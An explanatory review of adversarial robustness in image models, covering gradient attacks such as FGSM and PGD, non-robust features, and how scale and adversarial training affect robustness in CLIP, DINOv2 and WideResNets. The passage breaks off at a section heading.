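# Whether adversarial robustness improves with model scale and pretraining

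## What are non-robust features, and why might scale remove them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks for image recognition fail in this way, which matters wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, as in malware detection, face recognition or the filtering of banned images. A classifier that scores very well on ordinary photographs can fail because of a change that no person can see, so it is presumably using something in the picture that people do not use. One explanation is that the data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that really do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. Models and their training datasets have grown enormously since 2013,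 and it is not obvious whether that growth should make such patterns matter less or more.

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, had labelled correctly. The photograph looks the same to the eye, but GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (figure reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

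### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

That 0.007 is a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, usually written ε (epsilon). Croce and Hein (2020) state the rule formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly, the attacker may submit any valid image $z$ within distance ε of $x$, and wins if the model misclassifies $z$.

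The most common measure of distance, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Another, $\ell_2$, is the overall length of the change, which an attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. Scores under the two measures are not directly comparable. Under either measure, the budget is meant to allow only changes that would not matter to a person, and it works only while it is small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which no classifier could be expected to identify.

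The faint pattern on the panda was computed from the gradient of the network's loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value by the full budget in that direction, a method they named the fast gradient sign method. They also explained why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The budget per pixel stays fixed while $n$ runs to thousands, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total.

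Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger and now standard version. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel value that is outside the budget back within it (the "projection"), recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats, typically for 7 to 100 steps.

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the model's weights, which makes them white-box attacks. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but can send the model many trial images and observe its outputs. The attacker can also make an adversarial example on a model they own and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. How robust a network appears depends heavily on the type of attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget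 of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under white-box PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. When the seven-step attack came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. When it came from a copy trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, so testing with that attack alone would make the network look almost immune.

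The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has searched for a change within the budget that would cause an error. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs that the attack turns into errors. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because the search may have missed changes that would cause errors. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences, and in all but two cases found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

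One of the causes they identified is that when a network is extremely confident in its answers, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and the apparent robustness disappears. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that rescaling does not affect. FAB, also white-box, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. Square Attack uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries per image. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes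 it as a popular benchmark.

### Adversarial training

Standard training picks the weights that make the average loss on ordinary data small. Nothing in that goal concerns an attacker. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker into the goal itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that maximizes the loss $L$. The trainer then looks for weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network, then does an ordinary update on the images PGD produced. The attacks must be fresh each time because the network keeps changing. This is called adversarial training. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight passes through the network instead of one.

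PGD was not guaranteed to find a strong attack, since the inner problem has many separate peaks and PGD could get stuck on a low one. So Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses, and no outlier was far above the rest. This suggests, but does not prove, that a cleverer gradient attack would not do much better. With the same wide architecture, accuracy on ordinary images was 95.2% after standard training but 87.3% after adversarial training.

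### Features that predict but that people cannot see

Earlier explanations of why these harmful changes exist mostly treated them as a defect, either a fluke of finite training data or a side effect of the huge number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the attacker alters signals that really do help classify images.

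They define their terms for a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. ("How furry is this?" would be a feature, and so would some faint texture that nobody has a word for.) Then:

- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
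- It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image: $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is useful but fails that test for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose a texture scores +0.3 on average for cats and −0.3 for dogs. It is a weak but real clue, with a correlation of 0.3. If an invisible change can move the score by 1, an attacker can push it down on every cat and up on every dog. The correlation becomes −0.7, so the texture now points to the wrong animal. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attacker's budget, meaning the size of the change allowed, so a feature can be robust against a small budget and non-robust against a larger one. The standard training loss does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, so training will use any feature that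 helps predict the label.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features exist in real photographs and whether networks use them. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then chose a new target class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image until the network classified it as the target. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5, or about 2 brightness steps in 255 if spread evenly. They stored each altered image with the target as its label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with clear photographs of dogs given labels such as "ship". They trained a new network from scratch on this dataset alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

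It got 63.3% of them right, where guessing would get 10%. That version chose the targets at random. In a harsher version the target was always the next class on the list, so that every dog carried the label "frog". Here everything a person can see in the training images teaches a consistent wrong lesson, and a network that learned it would do worse than chance on the real test. It got 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with nine broad classes, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. (Those are harder to judge, since 118 of the 203 original categories behind the nine classes are breeds of dog. The CIFAR-10 numbers are the ones to remember.)

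As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction using an adversarially trained network to generate the alterations. Accuracy on the normal test fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets. The network trained on next-class targets had learned from the visible features, and it scored 65.5% on test labels shifted by one class in the same way. So the useful signal in the main experiment came from the particular changes that fool a standard network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some trace of visible features may leak into the random-target version. Leakage is a much less plausible explanation in the next-class version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

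The other experiment works by subtraction. Take an adversarially trained network and a training image. Start from some unrelated image and adjust it until the network's last internal layer gives nearly the same values for both. Keep the original label. What the robust network uses is now present in the new image, while any other pattern comes from the unrelated starting picture and carries no information about the label. Doing this for the whole training set gives a "robust dataset". Doing it with a standard network as the guide gives a "non-robust dataset". Ilyas and colleagues then applied standard training to each, with no attacks involved, and measured accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set:

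| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the third row, changing the training data but not the training method raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48%. This is still lower than adversarial training achieves. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to how odd the new images look. A network trained on them reached 62% robust accuracy on held-out images made by the same process, compared with 48% on normal images.

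The account also explains why transfer attacks work. Two networks trained on similar photographs will pick up many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features for one network will often reverse them for the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the mislabelled-looking images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

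Researchers dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability non-robust features explain, and critics have built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature at all. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make a model vulnerable as long as nothing in training discourages their use.

Non-robust features are alien in one narrow sense, which is that a model can predict with them but people cannot perceive them. They hold up on new images, so they are not noise. Using them is not a mistake by the standard of training either, since training rewards only correct labels and gives no special standing to a tail or a pair of ears. These features are linked to human perception only through the perturbation budget. People do not notice changes that small, so they cannot have been relying on a pattern that such changes can reverse.

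### Worst case and average case

"Robustness" can also mean coping with ordinary image degradation, such as blur, compression, snow and bad lighting, and much of the confusion about scale comes from mixing this up with adversarial robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines both for a classifier $f$. Corruption robustness is the average $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$ over corruptions $c$ that occur with their everyday frequency. Adversarial robustness is the minimum $\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, where $b$ is a small budget, so it depends on the single perturbation most harmful to that particular classifier. To measure corruption robustness, the paper introduces ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, from motion blur to frost, at five levels of severity.

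A model can handle random noise well and still fail on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this in a small experiment on handwritten digits in 2014. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. An early form of adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes to an image mostly cancel each other out, so learning to ignore them teaches a network very little about changes that all push its output the same way.

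Large pretrained models have the same gap, and it is wider. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) use "robustness" for the average case and "security" for the worst case. They tested a small version of DINOv2, a Meta image model trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, with a simple classifier on top. It scored 96.3% on clean photographs, 94.5% on heavily blurred ones and 95.8% after strong JPEG compression. Under a white-box attack that changed pixel values by a typical 2.5 steps in 255, it scored 0.0%. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, fell from 55.95% to 0.03% at the same attack strength. That attack did not use the classification task and only pushed the model's internal description of the image as far as possible from the original.

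People who say that scale makes models robust tend to cite two findings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that larger models do better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on photographs from other sources. Both findings are about the average case and don't measure robustness to an attacker. Under attack, CLIP's accuracy dropped to 0.03%. Even in the average case, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally fails to beat standard models on changes other than new sources of natural images.

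*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but its tests did not search for changes that would fool a given model, and they had no perturbation budget. The "attacks" were random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks laid over the picture, manipulations with added objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. In the fitted scaling laws, ten times as many parameters went with an attack success rate about 13 points lower, and ten times as much data with one about 3 points lower. Bigger models usually get more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to about half a point. They acknowledge the limits of their tests and leave gradient attacks to future work.

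Their best performer was DINOv2-G, the largest of its family, with an attack success rate of only 10.3%. Pulfer and colleagues used gradients to attack the same model on the task of finding other photographs of a given building. Its score on the easy setting fell from 85.2 to 7.4 out of 100. The smaller versions fell to between 0.6 and 1.6, so size may have helped, but not much that a user would notice. The tasks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a law fitted to random changes clearly does not predict what an attacker can do.

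Average-case robustness matters in its own right, since a self-driving car encounters fog far more often than it encounters an attacker. Scale has not solved this problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six industry-scale models from OpenAI and Meta on everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness or contrast changes, and found them generally non-robust. But non-robust features are defined by the worst change within a budget, so only worst-case tests can show whether a model has stopped relying on them.

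### Two expectations about scale

Scale might remove non-robust features if models rely on them only because they have too little capacity or data to learn what people see. Mądry and colleagues found some support for this. A boundary that does not cross a box around any image has to be more complex than one that only separates the images, and their small networks could not learn it. Under adversarial training, those networks predicted the same class every time, while larger ones learned. Larger networks also did somewhat better after standard training, though only against weak one-step attacks. A theorem known as the law of robustness also suggests that a model needs many parameters to fit its data smoothly. But a bigger model with more data might instead learn more of every predictive pattern, including those people can't see, because standard training rewards only accurate prediction.

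Ilyas and colleagues make the pessimistic guess precise in a toy problem, where the learner must tell apart two overlapping clouds of points. With unlimited data, standard training recovers the true shape of the clouds exactly, but the resulting classifier is still vulnerable. A mismatch between the directions in which the data vary little and the way the attacker's budget measures distance causes the weakness, and more data from the same source does not change it. The toy problem does not settle the question for real photographs, because they are not two clouds of points and a larger dataset usually adds new kinds of image as well as more of the old kind. It would help to measure how the robust accuracy of standard-trained models, under white-box attack at a fixed budget, changes as the models and their datasets grow.

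## Do bigger image models resist attack without being trained to?

Larger image models with only standard training usually take a slightly larger change to fool, but that change is still far too small for a person to see. With the size of change researchers normally allow, an attacker who has the weights can reduce the accuracy of both small and large models to roughly 0%. Model size helps much more against visible distortions. The scaling laws from Zimmerli and colleagues cover only those distortions.

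### Supervised models, 2021 to 2023

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) of several sizes. A ResNet slides small filters across the picture, while a ViT cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The models learned from 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images, and all had their final training on ImageNet.

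The attack was white-box with a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step. Even that lowered the accuracy of every model. Models kept more of their accuracy if they were larger or had more pretraining data. Among models pretrained on 300 million images, the benefit of size under PGD levelled off above about 300 million parameters. The evidence for that plateau comes mostly from ResNets, which went up to 965 million parameters, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues left their largest transformer out of the attack tests.

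Their PGD attack was also weak. It took eight steps of an eighth of a brightness level each, just enough to reach the edge of the budget if every step went the same way. A stronger attack would probably have found more errors. On corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, errors in the same model families fell steadily with size, with no sign of a plateau.

Adversarial examples made on a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and the same was true in reverse. If attacks transfer because two networks have learned the same non-robust features, this suggests that the two designs learn partly different ones. However, the attacks could change each pixel by only one brightness step, which leaves little room for any transfer.

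Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, used a stronger attack, AutoAttack, and searched for the smallest budget at which it fooled the model on each of 1,000 photographs. They then plotted the share of photographs on which the attack failed at each budget. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks such as ResNets, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to those papers' different budgets.

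Their standard-trained models had between 8 million and 290 million parameters, and size was only weakly related to robustness. The curves for small and large versions of a design lay close together because all of them dropped so quickly. Some of the models with high clean accuracy dropped fastest. (Size did help once Liu and colleagues used adversarial training.)

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images, had no consistent effect. It made ViT and ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network) more robust, but it made Swin (a transformer that processes images at several scales) less robust. The largest ViT with this pretraining was the most robust standard-trained model. Liu and colleagues guess that ViT benefits because it has few built-in assumptions about images, so extra data helps it avoid relying on spurious patterns.

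Results for self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, were just as mixed. MoCo v3, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, improved robustness. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches, reduced robustness according to the paper's main text but improved it according to the appendix. I would not draw strong conclusions from differences this small and unstable.

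By contrast, ImageNet-21k pretraining helped every design handle visible changes to pictures. The largest ViT's average score over ten test sets of ordinary, degraded and restyled pictures rose from 35.4 to 57.4.

### CLIP under white-box attack

CLIP was trained on a much larger dataset, 400 million captioned images from the web. In zero-shot use, it is given the possible class names as text and picks the one that best matches the image, with no further training. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* attacked six of OpenAI's CLIP image encoders on ImageNet. RN50x4 and RN50x16 are versions of ResNet-50 that use roughly 4 and 16 times the compute.

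| CLIP image encoder | Clean accuracy | Query-only attack, 8/255 | One gradient step, 8/255 | Repeated gradient steps, 8/255 | Median smallest fooling change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 59.9% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.05 |
| RN101 | 62.3% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0% | 0.08 |
| RN50x4 | 66.3% | 37.6% | 12.2% | 0% | 0.08 |
| RN50x16 | 70.7% | 49.0% | 14.6% | 0% | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 41.0% | 10.2% | 0% | 0.20 |
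| ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 42.8% | 6.7% | 0% | 0.23 |

The middle columns give accuracy under attack. The query-only attack estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and the repeated-step attack is closely related to PGD. The last column comes from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest input that changes the model's answer.

Accuracy under the query-only attack rises from 30.5% for RN50 to 49.0% for RN50x16, partly because the larger model has better clean accuracy. Repeated gradient steps reduce accuracy to zero at every size, so the query-only test alone would overstate how much scale protects a model. The median smallest change needed to fool the model (last column) more than doubles, but it is still about an eighth of one brightness step. One full step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, is over four times the median change needed to fool even the most resistant of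 these encoders.

So accuracy falls below 50% well before the budget reaches 1/255. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also reports that unmodified CLIP's accuracy under attack is 0.29% on one of its test sets and 0.00% on another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on adversarial examples helps considerably but somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

CLIP's pretraining may even have reduced its robustness. The repeated-step attack needed a median change of about one brightness step to fool a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, but only about a quarter of a step to fool CLIP's ViT-B/16. The comparison is not quite fair to CLIP, which has lower clean accuracy and was not trained on the ImageNet classes. If images that a model already misclassifies count as needing no change, they lower CLIP's median further.

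*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested how a single brightness step affects a subtler task, telling whether a small photograph comes from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. The two collections are similar but have different classes. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random pair of images, one from each collection, in the right order. Guessing gives 50% and people score about 96%. A large pretrained ViT, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, scored 97.98%, and zero-shot CLIP scored 94.68%.

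Fort then altered 128 of the CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255. The ViT's score fell to 41.33% and CLIP's to below 10%, which means CLIP ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The ViT had scored slightly higher than people on the original images, but it evidently did not judge them as people do.

Fort also found that using lower-resolution images made detection more robust. This complicates comparisons of model size, because larger models often take larger images as input. On Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the total effect of changing each pixel value by a fixed amount grows with the number of pixel values. A larger model could therefore be easier to attack largely because of its input size rather than what it has learned.

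### A scaling law for visible changes

Zimmerli and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Across their 36 models, attack success rate falls along a fitted line:

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

For a model with 100 million parameters, the logarithm is 8 and the line gives 141.18 − 107.12, or about 34%. For a billion parameters, the logarithm is 9 and the line gives about 21%. If extended, the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the actual trend has to flatten somewhere.

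Individual models can fall far from the trend line. PaliGemma, a Google model that combines an image encoder with a language model, is the largest of the 36 at 2.9 billion parameters. The line predicts an attack success rate of 14% for PaliGemma, but its actual rate, averaged over the six kinds of change, is 32%. A version of Swin with 198 million parameters has a rate of 16.8%, well below the predicted 30%.

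The benefit of more data is much smaller, and it comes mostly from the correlation between dataset size and model size, which is 0.59 with both on a logarithmic scale. The line fitted to data alone drops 3.16 points per tenfold increase, but this includes some of the effect of model size. In the joint fit, the drops per tenfold increase are 12.53 points for model size and 0.46 for data. These slopes imply that, in this set of models, ten times the data typically came with about 1.6 times the parameters. The extra parameters account for about 2.7 of the 3.16 points.

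Even so, 0.46 probably understates the effect of more data within one training recipe. Two CLIP models of the same design, trained on data selected by the same method, had rates of 27.1% with 400 million pictures and 24.3% with 2.5 billion, a drop of 2.8 points for about six times the data. The joint fit also includes small, carefully chosen datasets whose models do very well, which pulls the estimated effect of data volume towards zero.

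Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data can matter more than the volume. The clearest example is DINOv2, which Meta trained on curated images. Google's SigLIP 2 encoders were trained on 22 billion images, about 155 times as many as DINOv2, but attacks succeed about 16% of the time on the best SigLIP 2 model and 10.3% of the time on the largest DINOv2. The conclusion is plausible, but the two models were also trained with different methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to curation.

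The four DINOv2 models allow a cleaner test of size because they all used the same image collection. The average across the six kinds of change falls from 32.6% for the smallest model to 10.3% for the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters. This is a drop of about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters, almost exactly the slope of the general line. The family lies about 10 points below that line.

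Zimmerli and colleagues laid half-transparent geometric masks over photographs from ten easy classes and asked six people to name the objects. The people got 93% right, the second-smallest DINOv2 got 87%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 26%.

### The same models under a gradient attack

In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked the same four DINOv2 sizes on ImageNet with 30 steps of white-box PGD. The budget was 8/255, and an extra limit on the overall change kept the typical pixel value within about 2.5/255 of the original. The table compares their results with those of Zimmerli and colleagues.

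| DINOv2 version | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, visible changes | Attack success rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 million | 80.0% | 32.6% | 100% |
| Base | 87 million | 83.4% | 22.1% | 100% |
| Large | 306 million | 85.5% | 12.6% | 99.6% |
| Giant | 1.14 billion | 85.2% | 10.3% | 99.6% |

Increasing the number of parameters fiftyfold removed two thirds of the failures under visible changes but almost none under PGD. Four variants with a small addition to the architecture reached at most 0.9% accuracy under attack. On a second task, labelling every part of a scene, scores fell from 41–47 to 2.8–4.7, with the larger models at the upper end.

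The two columns can differ this much because only PGD searches for a change that fools the particular model. A model can learn to cope with distortions chosen in advance by training on ordinary pictures, some of which show animals behind fences or objects in odd lighting. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet failed on 56.5% of the artistic renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, while the best SigLIP 2 model failed on 4.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that web-scale collections already contain many such pictures. PGD computes its change from the finished model's weights, so no ordinary dataset can supply examples of it in advance.

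Zimmerli and colleagues also examine the most harmful mask for each model, and describe DINOv2 as resilient even in this worst case. For the largest version, that mask succeeded 26.6% of the time. But the masks came from a short fixed list, whereas an attacker can adjust every pixel value separately, within a limit on the size of the changes. A typical 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 such values.

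The harmful changes are also very specific, and everyday edits can undo some of them. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used PGD with a budget of 3/255 to cut the smallest DINOv2's accuracy on everyday photographs from 94.89% to 0.00%. Mirroring the attacked images left to right raised accuracy to 31.45%, and JPEG compression raised it to 52.69%. These edits are a weak defence, however, because another attack, designed to survive such edits, cut those figures to 1.18% and 2.75%. Accuracy with blurring was higher, at 69.72%, but that test did not use an attack tailored to blur.

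Belousov and colleagues also attacked SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, inside PaliGemma. The attacks pushed the encoder's output away from its original value, again within 3/255, and PaliGemma then answered questions about the pictures. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, accuracy fell from 77.12% to 51.79% under PGD and 32.70% under the stronger attack. This is weak evidence that SigLIP is more robust than DINOv2, which scored zero, because the attacks were not designed to cause wrong answers and a language model can often guess a likely answer from the question alone.

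In one application, bigger models did worse. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used DINOv2 to spot defects in manufactured objects from four normal examples. The smallest of three versions was best on clean images, and its lead grew under PGD at 8/255. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes in the input. All three versions had a defence, so the result does not show how undefended models compare. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested a different defence, a model that removes noise from the image before DINOv2 processes it, and found the same trade-off between protection and accuracy at every size.

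The attack is strong enough to fool all the DINOv2 models, so its success rates of 99.6% and 100% can't show whether the larger ones rely slightly less on non-robust features. The CLIP figures are more informative because they measure the smallest change to an image that fools the model. Using 16 times the compute made the median change about 2.5 times larger. Three ResNets and heavily rounded figures are weak evidence for a trend, but even on a generous reading, compute would have to increase several thousand times more before the median image could withstand a change of 8/255.

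## How far does scaling up adversarial training go for images?

Adversarial training improves with scale, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2017 to 74% in 2024, and extra training images account for a large part of the rise. Another doubling of compute would add less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, gains from scale have been larger and had not levelled off in the largest published runs. On both datasets, robust models still make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best standard models do.

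### The CIFAR-10 record

The scores below come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image models with AutoAttack and also records lower scores from stronger attacks. All the networks are WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer. In a name such as WRN-70-16, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
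|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

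The first network is from Mądry and colleagues. By 2020, better training methods and larger networks had added 13 points without any extra images. The two 2020 rows come from the same paper and use the same network, so the 8.7-point difference between them is a fair estimate of how much the extra images helped.

Extra images don't need human labels. Prach and Lampert (2024) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that a standard network can label most new images correctly as long as nobody has attacked them.

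Network size mattered less, and mainly when there was plenty of data. In the same 2020 paper, a network with 36 million parameters reached 62.8% with the extra photographs, and one with about 270 million reached 65.9%. Without them, a WRN-34-20 reached 56.8%, and the much deeper but slightly narrower WRN-70-16 reached only 57.1%.

From 2021, researchers replaced the extra photographs with synthetic ones from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. The 2023 network had half as many synthetic images as the 2021 network of the same size, but they came from a better generator, and its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher. (Other details of the training may have changed too.)

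In late 2026, the 73.71% from 2024 is still first on the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the same WRN-94-16's score under AutoAttack to 75.28% by adding an operator that suppresses small variations in the trained network's internal features. A stronger attack, adapted to the operator, cut this to 73.10%, slightly less than the network scored without the operator. The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and with one trained on CIFAR-100, so the operator probably made the standard attack less effective without making the networks more robust.

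The best ImageNet score on the leaderboard, at a budget of 4/255, is 62.12%. It also comes from a network with this operator, so a better attack might reduce it too. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard is therefore incomplete, and it lacks a 2024 ImageNet result of 71.0%, described below.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

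The current CIFAR-10 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more compute would eventually solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. With their fitted constants, it is:

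$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and it shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows. The second is the loss from having too little data, and it shrinks as the number of training images $D$ grows. The third is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

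FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of the synthetic images are from those of real ones. Zero is a perfect match, and the best of the seven generators scored 1.65. A higher FID raises the floor and makes the second term smaller, so adding poor images reduces the loss less than adding good ones.

For the record network, $N$ is 366 million and $D$ is 500 million, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, so the floor makes up about 80% of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy:

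$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This gives 73.6% for the record network, almost exactly its actual score. (The match is partly lucky. The line predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, and the record network also trained on some real images.)

Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for a language model is $6\,ND$, where $D$ counts pieces of text. Part of the difference comes from the attack, which increases the computation in a training step from about three forward passes through the network to about 27. Ten PGD steps account for 20 of these, since each needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the image that takes the same amount of computation. The clean image takes another pass, and calculating the loss and updating the weights takes the remaining six. The rest of the difference arises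 because a WideResNet slides each filter across the whole picture, so each parameter takes part in about 290 operations per pass.

The formula also gives the best split between network size and data for a fixed amount of compute. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so doubling the compute means using about 1.4 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as many images. By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the rule by spending the same compute on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

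### What another doubling of compute buys

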